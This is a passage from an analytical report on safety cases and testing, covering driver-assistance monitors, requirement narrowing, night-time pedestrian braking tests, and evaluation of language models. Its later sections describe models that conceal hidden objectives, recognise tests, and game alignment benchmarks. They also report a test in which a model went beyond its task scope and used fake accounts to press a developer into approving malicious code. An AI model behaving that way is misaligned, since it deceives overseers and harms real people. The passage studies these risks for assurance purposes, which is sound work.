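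10<sup>−4</sup> × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10<sup>−4</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour,

which is about 100 times the limit. The same calculation for other shares gives these results:

| Share of the model's dangerous errors with a cause that also makes the monitor fail | Uncorrected errors per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | equal |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 2 times |
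| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 11 times |
| 1% | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | about 100 times |
| 10% | 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | about 1,000 times |

The side claim, which the developers have not tested, is that the monitor's failures are independent of the model's. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses less than 1% of real errors, they would need it to catch 299 in a row, and collecting that many errors would take about 3 million hours of driving. Showing that it misses less than 0.01% would again take 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours.

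Engineers can make independence more plausible through design. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving the guard a different type of input and running it on a separate computer. If a monitor uses satellite positioning to compare the car's position with a map, sun glare on a camera will not make it fail. The monitor and the model could still fail together where roadworks have moved the lanes, if the model follows the old markings and the map is out of date.

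They also suggest accepting some dependence and including it in the calculation. If the developers can defend only a claim that shared causes account for at most 1% of dangerous errors, they should claim a rate of about 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour. This rate doesn't meet the requirement, but it shows how much risk the rest of the system would have to remove.

Kläs and colleagues avoid assuming independence by testing the detector on the model's own failures. The measured detection rate then reflects any causes shared by model and detector failures, as long as the sample represents real use. In their stop-sign example, 100,000 images produce about 200 failures, of which the detector catches 85 (42.5%). Because the sample is small, they can claim a detection rate of only 30% at their strict confidence level of 99.99%. The method works well for a failure rate of 0.2%, which produces enough failures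 to study, but not for 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, which would produce almost none.

They are also cautious about detectors that recognise unsuitable conditions by comparing new inputs with familiar ones. Nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, so nobody can measure how often such a detector would miss unsuitable conditions. They recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence but leaving them out of the calculation. The effect of the GPS check is easier to estimate because a country's borders are known.

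A monitor can create a new hazard, as SMIRK's safety cage did when it rejected correct detections of the construction worker. Developers therefore have to test how often a monitor intervenes wrongly and what happens when it does.

### Answering doubts about the requirements

In 2020, Adelard held two workshops at which experts looked for defeaters in safety cases for autonomous systems. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss three of the results in detail, all of which are reasons to doubt that the requirements on a trained model are well-defined.

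The first problem is that nobody can trace a requirement to the part of the model that fulfils it. The proposed solution is to link more tests and simulations to the requirement, and to specify more clearly which cases the system can and cannot detect. The extra tests help, but some doubt remains about the cases that nobody tested.

The second doubt is about how to divide requirements among components. A model may handle one aspect of its task much better than another, which makes it hard to decide how much to require of it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding safeguards and monitors for the weak aspects, or changing the requirement to what the model can realistically achieve. Adding a monitor relies on the independence claim, so it can replace this doubt with doubt about independence.

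The third problem is that testers may struggle to derive test cases from a broad or ambiguous requirement. The solution is again more testing and better requirements. Trying to write the tests can itself help, because a tester who can't decide on the expected result has found a specific problem with the wording.

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that these answers may not remove the doubt. An answer may only reduce it enough for the rest of the evidence to be sufficient, or it may change the safety case's claim. For example, the developers of the lane-keeping car might respond to a doubt about snow by restricting the car to dry roads. They would no longer need evidence about snow, but the safety case would cover the car only on dry roads. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers must explain such limits clearly to the people who accept the risk, and pass them on to users, for instance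 through training.

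## When requirements are chosen or rewritten to be testable

Suppose two companies build the same delivery robot, and each identifies the same 100 safety requirements for it. The first company lists all 100, tests 90 and leaves the result column blank for the other ten. The second company drops the ten that are hard to test before drawing up its traceability matrix, runs the same 90 tests and reports that it has traced every requirement to a passed test.

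The evidence for the two robots is the same. But coverage is the number of requirements tested divided by the number listed, and the second company raised it from 90% to 100% by shortening the list. A reviewer learns more from the first matrix, because it lists ten requirements that nobody has tested. The reviewer can ask whether a proof or a monitor covers them, or can withhold approval. A reviewer of the second matrix would have to notice without help that ten requirements are missing.

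Listing hazards in the traceability matrix reveals only some dropped requirements. If a company drops the only requirement for a hazard, that hazard's row is empty. But if the hazard is "the robot hits a person" and the company drops a requirement about children while keeping one about adults, the row still looks complete.

### Why engineers want testable requirements

Engineers have good reasons to prefer requirements they can test. If a robot must move slowly near people, one engineer may build it to slow to 6 km/h within two metres of a person, while another expects 3 km/h within five metres. Both will believe they are right until somebody writes a pass rule. A vague requirement is also hard to violate, because its owner can always argue that 6 km/h is slow. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to break down vague claims until evidence can refute them as well as support them.

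Clear tests also give developers something to aim for. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, pedestrian-braking systems avoided 60% of collisions in the American motoring club AAA's night-time tests in 2025, up from none in 2019. Nobody could have measured this improvement without tests, though testing may not have caused it.

Preferring testable requirements does harm when it determines which requirements get onto the list. The aircraft software standard DO-178C asks for high-level requirements to be verifiable, not necessarily testable. A team that treats the two as the same might delete "the robot must never enter a motorway", even though a map and a physical barrier could be good evidence that it is met.

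### Leaving out what is hard to test

Omission is easiest to see in organisations that explain their choices. Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for the safety of new cars in Europe, spent three years working out how to add realistic variation to its tests. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, lists three criteria for choosing the variations: they had to matter in real crashes, challenge current cars, and be feasible for laboratories to repeat. The last criterion has nothing to do with how dangerous a situation is. Fog, for example, is dangerous but hard to reproduce exactly on a test track.

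Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) still covers conditions that are hard to stage, such as rain, fog and low sun, by letting manufacturers supply their own field data. If a car brakes hard enough in the tests, the manufacturer must also supply a dossier showing that it rarely brakes without cause in real driving, which a few runs on a track could not establish. A manufacturer's dossier is weaker evidence than an independent test, but it allows the requirement to be kept and gives a reviewer something to question.

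### Replacing a requirement with a convenient measure

A team can also keep a requirement's row in the traceability matrix but change the requirement itself. SMIRK's borrowed accuracy threshold of 93% and the lane detector's 0.889 are both measurable numbers used where the requirement should have specified a safety property.

Replacing a requirement with a more testable one is a normal step in a safety case if the original stays in place and a side claim connects the two. It becomes a problem when the developer deletes the original, because then nobody has to defend the side claim.

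For the delivery robot, the original requirement might be that it must not injure anyone, and the replacement that it travel at no more than 3 km/h near people. If the robot trips and injures an elderly man at 2 km/h, it has met the replacement requirement but violated the original. A reviewer who sees both requirements can ask about tripping. If only the speed limit remains, the accident doesn't count as a failure.

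### Tuning a system to a known test

A test result also loses value when developers repeatedly use the same test to decide what to change. Adelard distinguishes validation data, which developers use to check a model's performance during training, from completely independent test data. A team that keeps going back to its test data after each round of training is using them as validation data.

Suppose a model must miss fewer than 1% of pedestrians, and the test is 299 images without a miss. A model that misses exactly 1% has just under a 5% chance of passing. Now suppose the team trains a new version after every failed test, and none is any better than the last. If the versions miss different images, the chance that at least one of them passes grows quickly:

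| Versions tested on the same 299 images | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Real versions of a model tend to miss some of the same images, which makes a lucky pass less likely than the table shows. But the team may look at the images the model missed and train it on similar ones. A model with a 1% miss rate misses about three of the 299 images, so the team can pass the test by correcting three errors, and the model may hardly improve on other images.

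If version 20 passes, an accurate test report can still mislead, because a reader will assume 95% confidence. The report should therefore include how many versions the team tried on those images. If version 20 still has a 1% miss rate, it would again have only a 5% chance of passing on 299 new images.

A team that expects to need several attempts can agree in advance to stop after 20 attempts or the first pass, while someone outside the team keeps the images and reports only "pass" or "fail". With 597 images instead of 299, a version whose failure rate is at the allowed limit has at most a 0.25% chance of passing, so the chance that any of 20 such versions passes is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. Twenty attempts therefore need only about twice as many images as one, but the 5% bound no longer holds if anyone shows the team which images a version missed.

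Physical tests have the same weakness. Unlike some language models, a car can't recognise a test, but its developers know in advance what the test will be. Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP told Auto Express that some manufacturers were "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests", although others designed consistently for real roads. In Euro NCAP's research on four cars, some that scored well in the standard scenario braked much less after small changes, such as adding traffic cones beside the road or a parked car on the near side.

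### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an even simpler change by dressing the mannequin differently. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small 2023 SUVs at night, driving each at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a pedestrian crossing.

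The mannequin crossed from either side of the road, under three levels of street lighting (none, 10 lux and 20 lux). It wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints and limbs. That makes 24 conditions with low beams, and two more used high beams and black clothing. The researchers tested each of these 26 conditions up to three times, stopping early when a car's response was consistent. They made 167 runs in total, and the car hit the mannequin in 59% of them.

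| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 55 | 59 | 53 |
| Runs with a collision | 84% | 88% | 2% |
| Average speed reduction, all runs | 22% | 41% | 98% |
| Black clothing, low beams | slowed only under street lighting | slowed by 30% to 84% | avoided every collision |
| Reflective jacket | never slowed | slowed by 53% to 62% | avoided every collision |
| Reflective strips | never slowed | never slowed | avoided all but one collision |

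The result for the strips is the most worrying, because strips help human drivers recognise a moving person. The jacket's effect was mixed. On an unlit road, the Mazda slowed by 53% for the jacket and 30% for plain black, but under the brightest lighting it slowed by 62% for the jacket and 84% for black.

The researchers chose the conditions, and three models can't represent all cars, so the 59% can't be used to estimate how often such cars hit people at night. The difference between the cars is more informative because the Forester avoided nearly every collision, which shows that a car already on sale could do the task.

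Laboratories use a standard mannequin so that they can compare cars fairly, and it is designed to look like a person to a car's sensors. But a requirement to avoid pedestrians covers people in any clothing, including the reflective gear that road workers wear. If a developer links that requirement to a pass with the standard mannequin, the test supports the requirement only for people dressed like the mannequin.

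Kidd and Spivey suspect that the specification "may encourage narrow design" of the braking software. Their experiment can't confirm this because it shows how the cars behaved, not how they were developed. Reflections might disrupt a camera even if its developers had never heard of the standard test. Kidd and Spivey also suggest that the software may have processed the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. Whatever the cause, tests without reflective clothing could not have revealed the problem.

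Night-time performance matters because people rely on reflective clothing at night. In earlier IIHS research, pedestrian braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads (Carrier Management, 2025).

The study did not establish whether real workwear, with strips on fluorescent fabric, would cause the same failures. In AAA's tests, according to AASHTO Journal, the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance workers sometimes improved a car's performance and sometimes caused it to lose the pedestrian completely.

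In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published a test of emergency braking assistants in six current car models (also reported in ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten*, 2026). Hesse's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports that all six cars stopped at night for an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but nearly all braked too late or not at all for one in standard reflective workwear. All six detected a child-sized dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when the dummy wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes CLA detected a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car.

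ADAC set a different test speed for each car, so the results can't be used to rank the models. It suspects that the failures come more from the software that classifies road users than from the sensors. If so, updates could fix many of them.

### What changed in the tests

In January 2026, Euro NCAP made it harder for manufacturers to tune cars to its tests. For a car approaching a braking vehicle, the old test had four cases. The new one has a grid of eleven speed combinations and seven impact points. Manufacturers predict how their car will perform in each cell of a grid like this, and the laboratory checks a random selection, usually three cells from the standard range and two from a more demanding one. In some tests, the laboratory also adds a random variation, such as a pedestrian who walks slightly faster.

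Random selection makes it risky for a manufacturer to prepare for only a few cases, but it can easily miss a small weakness. If the manufacturer's predictions are wrong for 2 cells out of 20, three random checks will miss both about 72% of the time.

Clothing plays a smaller part in the new scheme. Euro NCAP's researchers tried a high-visibility jacket during development, and the score now includes a variation called "appearance", which covers the colour and accessories of whatever the car might hit. But Euro NCAP accepts the manufacturer's field data for it and lists no track test. The track variations in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) cover speed, starting position, clutter, obstruction and glare, but not clothing. Appearance is one of 13 variations that, according to Palao and colleagues, together make up about a tenth of the score, so a car that can't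 detect reflective clothing would lose few points.

Field data could cover more kinds of clothing than any track test, but that is a poor reason to rely on field data alone, because putting a high-visibility jacket on a mannequin is cheap and Euro NCAP's own researchers have already done it. Laboratories would have to agree on a standard jacket, as they already have for the mannequin.

### When narrowing a requirement is legitimate

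Developers often have good reason to narrow a requirement. A delivery robot that only ever works indoors doesn't need to detect cyclists in the rain, and a requirement to do so would use up testing time for no benefit. The second company in the thought experiment might even have been right to drop some of its ten. Narrowing is defensible if it meets these conditions:

1. **The loss is on record.** The developer keeps the original requirement and writes down which cases the narrower one leaves out.
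2. **The use matches.** The system works only where the omitted cases don't arise, or another safeguard with its own evidence covers them.
3. **The people at risk know.** This includes people who never bought or agreed to use the system.
4. **The results didn't decide it.** The developer fixes the narrower requirement before testing, or tests it again on new data.

Suppose a carmaker finds that its braking system misses people in reflective workwear and wants to narrow the requirement to pedestrians in ordinary clothes. It can easily meet the first condition by adding a sentence to the safety case, and the fourth by running new tests.

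The second condition is much harder to meet. A driver can't choose who crosses the road, and if the car could tell that a pedestrian was wearing reflective clothing, it could probably brake for them. The carmaker could switch the system off at night, but that would remove whatever protection it gives people in dark clothes. The driver might count as the other safeguard, since the system only assists, but the carmaker would then need evidence that drivers notice pedestrians in reflective clothing and brake in time when the car doesn't.

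The third condition isn't met either. The owner's manual can warn the driver, but a road worker won't read it. Even a worker who knew about the problem could do little, because taking off the jacket would make them harder for human drivers to see.

The carmaker should therefore keep the original requirement and mark it as not met for reflective clothing, so that nobody reading the matrix concludes that the car brakes for all pedestrians. The carmaker may not need to withdraw the system, which may still prevent many other collisions.

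The same system could meet all four conditions on a shuttle in a fenced depot. The operator would issue everyone the same vest, let nobody in without it, and explain that the shuttle may not brake for other reflective clothing. The developer would then test the shuttle with that vest by day and at night, including with some vests that are dirty or half covered by a backpack.

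## Requirements and tests for general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model may help one person with a tax return and run commands on a company's servers for another, so its developer can't list its users and uses the way the operator of a fenced depot can list who will be inside and what they will wear. With hardly any operational design domain to start from, the developer has no obvious way to derive requirements from hazards. Developers still write requirements and run tests, but they often document the two separately, so a reader who wants to trace requirements to tests has to reconstruct the links.

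### What counts as a requirement and what counts as a test

Requirements for these models come mainly from published behaviour rules, risk thresholds and legal duties. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its behaviour rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a constitution. Some rules are precise enough to test, such as OpenAI's rule that a refusal should typically take one sentence. Others, such as its rule that a model be "rationally optimistic", require the tester to judge what counts as rational optimism.

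A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has promised to take further precautions. It is similar to the numerical limits used in other industries, but it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concerns Anthropic's threshold for models that automate AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much more they could do.

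Legal duties are even broader. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, relies mostly on disclosure and incident reports.

Testers use evaluations and adversarial testing. In an evaluation, they give the model a set of prompts or tasks and score its responses. If the prompts are a fair sample of some population of prompts, the score estimates the model's failure rate on that population. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people or other models search for an input that makes the model break a rule. A single such input shows that the model does not meet a requirement never to break that rule. A failed search is harder to interpret because the result also depends on the searchers' skill and how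 long they tried.

### The requirements behind the GPT-5 system card

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a long document about its tests and safeguards. OpenAI published the card for GPT-5, a model it has since replaced, in August 2025. The card makes many claims about safety but rarely states the requirements they are supposed to satisfy. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, a paper for the 2026 MoDRE workshop on requirements engineering, worked backwards from the claims:

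1. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and one in machine learning, marked each statement about something the system can or can't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced.
2. They reviewed the claims with a third expert, who specialises in requirements and safety-critical systems, in meetings that took about ten hours over three weeks.
3. The annotators wrote requirements that would explain the claims. All three then merged similar requirements and agreed on the meaning of ambiguous words such as "deception".
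4. They recorded which claims address which requirements.

This produced 74 claims and 22 requirements, with very uneven support.

| Requirement, shortened | Claims linked to it |
|---|---|
| Little or no chemical or biological capability | 29 |
| Proper safeguards in the model and the system around it | 14 |
| Fewer hallucinations than previous models | 4 |
| Ongoing research into users' emotional dependency and distress | 3 |
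| Support for many languages | 1 |
| Fairness | 1 |

Every requirement has at least one linked claim, but only because the researchers derived the requirements from the claims. The study therefore can't reveal a requirement that OpenAI never addressed. The second delivery-robot company's matrix had the same limitation.

A claim linked to a requirement is also not necessarily evidence that the requirement is met. The requirement on emotional dependency has three linked claims, but Khuu and colleagues found no evidence in the card that directly supports it. The requirement describes an intention to do research, so a tester couldn't check it by observing the model. Emotional dependency can be a serious hazard. A lawsuit filed the month GPT-5 was released alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life, in conversations from before the release.

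The card's only evidence for fairness is the results of BBQ, a bias benchmark. The card doesn't define fairness, so a reader can't judge how much of it the benchmark covers.

Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models, such as requirements for less deception or fewer hallucinations. These are easy to turn into pass rules. But if the previous model deceived users in 10% of cases, a model that does so in 9% meets the requirement, so somebody still has to argue that the earlier model was safe enough to serve as a baseline.

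For the requirement with 29 claims, the researchers diagrammed how OpenAI's evidence supports the conclusion. About half the evidence concerns safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The case on biological weapons also includes three strategies for assessing how much the model would help someone make such a weapon. The case on chemical weapons has only one threshold assessment besides the safeguards. The card discusses both types of weapon under one heading, so the difference is easy to miss.

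Reconstructed requirements can be wrong. One on the list is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a dangerous capability, so it probably intended something closer to the opposite. Khuu and colleagues recommend checking the list by interviewing the people who wrote the card, but OpenAI could remove the need for guesswork by publishing its requirements with the results.

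### Testing models against written rules

When a developer publishes its rules, outsiders can write tests for them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automates this. For each rule, a language model proposes situations in which the rule matters and turns them into prompts. For "be rationally optimistic", one situation is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The model under test responds, and a third model, the judge, reads the rule, some examples and the response, then decides whether the response complies.

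One study tested 16 models from six developers on 2,360 prompts, 20 for each rule. Its main measure uses a developer's model as both the candidate and the judge, on that developer's own rules. The study treats this as a minimum standard, since a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's rules in its own judgement.

| Rules | Number of rules | Prompts | Responses judged compliant |
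|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google's Sparrow rules | 23 | 460 | 64% |

The paper's introduction gives somewhat higher figures, 84% for Anthropic and 79% for OpenAI, and doesn't explain the difference.

These percentages don't estimate how often the models break their rules in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad responses. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in all three roles of the prompt search, which may have made the prompts harder for that model than for others. Each developer's score also depends on its own rules, so a developer with easier rules could score higher with a worse model.

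Twenty prompts per rule are enough to expose a common failure but not to confirm a strict limit. Even if a model complied on all 20 independent prompts, the result would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on less than about 14% of similar prompts.

A model can also score badly because the rule is flawed. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm requires a model to try to prevent the harm, but also to give only generic advice and say that it lacks expertise. Most models scored badly on this rule. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that models had lost marks for trying to prevent the harm, for example by explaining how to perform CPR. Training a model to score better on this test could make it less safe, because it might stop explaining CPR to people who need it.

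### What disagreement shows about the rules

Ahmed and colleagues found the CPR problem by reading individual responses. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faulty rules on a larger scale by finding prompts on which models disagree.

Researchers had language models write requests that force a choice between two values that can conflict, such as doing the task as asked and serving the interests of a business. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats. The model must either obey, which may mislead the board, or add caveats against the user's instructions.

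The researchers generated more than 410,000 such requests and collected responses from 12 models. Another model rated how strongly each response favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 12 ratings for each value and used the larger result as the measure of disagreement. Of 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

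They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, graded each response for compliance by majority vote. A response that the majority found non-compliant or ambiguous counted as a failure.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
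| Requests on which the 12 models disagree | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Requests on which OpenAI's models disagree | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Models that respond differently are, unsurprisingly, less likely to all comply. The last column is more informative. If five models try different responses and none complies, two rules may contradict each other, so that no response could satisfy both. Zhang and colleagues found such contradictions when they read the cases. Still, a shared failure doesn't prove that the rules conflict, since one company trained all five models and may have given them the same weakness. Ambiguous verdicts also count as failures, so part of the link between failures and unclear rules comes from how failures are counted.

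The opposite result can also reveal a gap. On some requests, the models gave very different responses and the graders passed all of them. In these cases the rules allow almost any response, so a pass is of little use in predicting what the model will do.

The graders agreed only moderately. Each pair reached the same verdict about 70% of the time, and the graders' Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models failed on 9.7% when failure was decided by majority vote, and on 49.4% when one grader's objection was enough. A developer could therefore change the reported rate about fivefold by changing only how it combines the graders' verdicts.

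Much of the graders' disagreement came from reading the rule's wording differently. A larger test would measure this disagreement more precisely but wouldn't reduce it. To resolve it, the developer has to rewrite the rule or add examples of borderline cases, and then have the graders try again. Better agreement would make the test more repeatable, but the rule could still be wrong. For example, graders could all agree that CPR instructions break the rule on imminent harm, even though the rule should allow them.

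### The argument about hidden objectives

Graders can at least read the responses that these rules govern. Other requirements concern something that need not appear in any response, such as whether the model has a hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues but conceals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no behavioural test can establish that a model has none. Their argument has these premises:

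1. Laws and policies now ask for evidence that models lack hidden objectives.
2. Evaluations and adversarial tests record only a model's observable outputs.
3. A model with a hidden objective could conceal it throughout testing.
4. Such a model would leave the same test record as a model without a hidden objective.
5. A record that would be the same in both cases can't show which kind of model produced it.

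Therefore behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective.

The first premise is the most doubtful. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, and inferred what kind of access to a model the evidence for each would require. But a law that requires developers to test for systemic risk doesn't necessarily require them to prove that a model has no hidden objective. They acknowledge that a company can comply through documents and self-assessment, that their coding is partly a matter of judgement, and that they checked only four of the 21 against the primary text. The rest of the argument, however, doesn't depend on what the law says, and applies to anyone who claims that a model has no hidden objective because it passed its tests.

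The claim that a model could conceal its objective throughout testing matters most, because concealment may be imperfect. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes 1,000 independent tests. If a model without a hidden objective would always pass, the assessor can use Bayes' theorem to update the 10% estimate, and the result depends on how likely a model with a hidden objective would be to fail each test.

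| Chance that one test exposes a hidden objective | Probability of a hidden objective after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100 | less than 0.001% |

The conclusion is strictly true only in the first row, where the tests provide no evidence. In the last row, the tests are excellent evidence. The developer doesn't know which row applies and can't tell from the test results, because all four describe the same 1,000 passes. To use the tests as evidence, the developer needs a separate reason to believe the model is bad at concealment.

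Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural testing as often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias, robustness to specified changes, or the presence of a capability. For example, if a model writes working code to break into a server, we know it has that capability without examining its internals. They use the term "fragile assurance" for cases where behavioural testing is inadequate, and they stress that a fragile claim may still be true.

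Defenders of testing point out that aircraft and medical devices also reach the market on incomplete evidence, with a safety case connecting that evidence to the claims. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know much more about how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. The reply is fair, and a language model's faults may also disappear when someone tests for them, which doesn't happen with an aircraft.

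### Models that recognise tests

Current models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers made this distinction while taking harmful actions such as blackmail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, because the tested cases may no longer represent the real ones. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model has a hidden objective, since it may just have noticed that the scenario is artificial.

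A recent incident shows how hard it is to interpret better test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

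Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models recognising the evaluation. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one that depends on recognising the evaluation may not, and a traceability matrix would show the same pass in both cases.

The original failures also don't directly show how often the model would fail in public use. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. The runs are still strong evidence against any claim that the model always stays within the limits of its task, and they came from a test of a different property, hacking ability.

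Developers can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them, but training on the same kinds of scenario creates another problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A carmaker can similarly tune a car to a known test, but here nobody has a settled way to measure the underlying property, which is whether a model might try to undermine human control.

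### Evidence from inside the model

If outputs can't separate the two kinds of model, their internal activity might. Seth and Sankarapu propose that outside evaluators supplement behavioural tests with three kinds of internal evidence:

- **A linear probe** is a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the model while it responds and predicts a property of the response, such as whether it is deceptive.
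- **Activation patching** changes the activity of particular components to find out whether they cause a behaviour.
- **A before-and-after comparison** checks whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training.

The cited results are promising. In one study, probes detected between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In an exercise with hidden objectives, teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to data, but the difference in access makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

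Even a good probe can be difficult to use as evidence. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, a probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. It could still help people decide which responses to read first. But the probe shares a weakness with the lane-keeping car's monitor. Researchers need known examples of deception to build the probe, and a real hidden objective might look different inside the model.

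The proposed pilot would require a probe to rank a deceptive response above an honest one at least 95% of the time, and would set minimum results for the other two methods. Independent evaluators would repeat the analysis in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome even if it failed. Parts of this are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but Seth and Sankarapu call the full set of methods aspirational for the largest models.

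The pilot also covers only claims that testers can check on a set of examples, such as "the model refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon". The harder claim that a model has no hidden objective can't be checked this way. Internal evidence could strengthen the refusal claim, but the pilot would leave the claim about hidden objectives largely unverified.

Researchers disagree about how much such methods can achieve. Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at Google DeepMind from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards more pragmatic methods. They also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable features, did worse on practical tasks than simple probes. They present Anthropic as the counterpoint, citing work which argues that it is becoming feasible to audit a model's internals for hidden objectives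 and sabotage, provided the developer gives auditors access.

These mixed results support adding internal evidence to a safety case but not relying on it alone. A warning from a probe is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of a warning is much weaker evidence because the probe may have missed the problem. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability isn't yet sufficient, and say internal evidence could become another form of fragile assurance. They propose three methods because a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the others. That is sensible, but no one has shown that the three fail independently. If the pilot doesn't work, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

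### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low as of July, up from the previous rating of "very low".

Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims, much as in a safety case. Among them are that widespread, undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, that the expected harm from known problems is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe. Another claim, that the threat modelling is sufficient, serves as a side claim because the rest of the argument covers only the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered.

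The first claim, which supports many of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the checks that Anthropic uses to detect and limit bad behaviour. Anthropic needs this claim before it can treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little misalignment. In the example with 1,000 tests, this claim is the separate reason to believe that the tests would have revealed a hidden objective.

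A reader can consistently accept that the risk is low and reject much of the argument for that conclusion, because the risk is low whatever a model's objectives are if the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument from limited capability is respectable, and its main premise is partly testable, although a model might hide what it can do. But it doesn't show whether the model is aligned, and it gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

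Three METR researchers reviewed the section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge the reasoning but couldn't examine the underlying systems or repeat the tests. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. The right of veto still weakens such reviews as evidence, because the public would never see one that the developer had blocked.

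METR had more information for its November review of the section on automated research, because Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers if it did.
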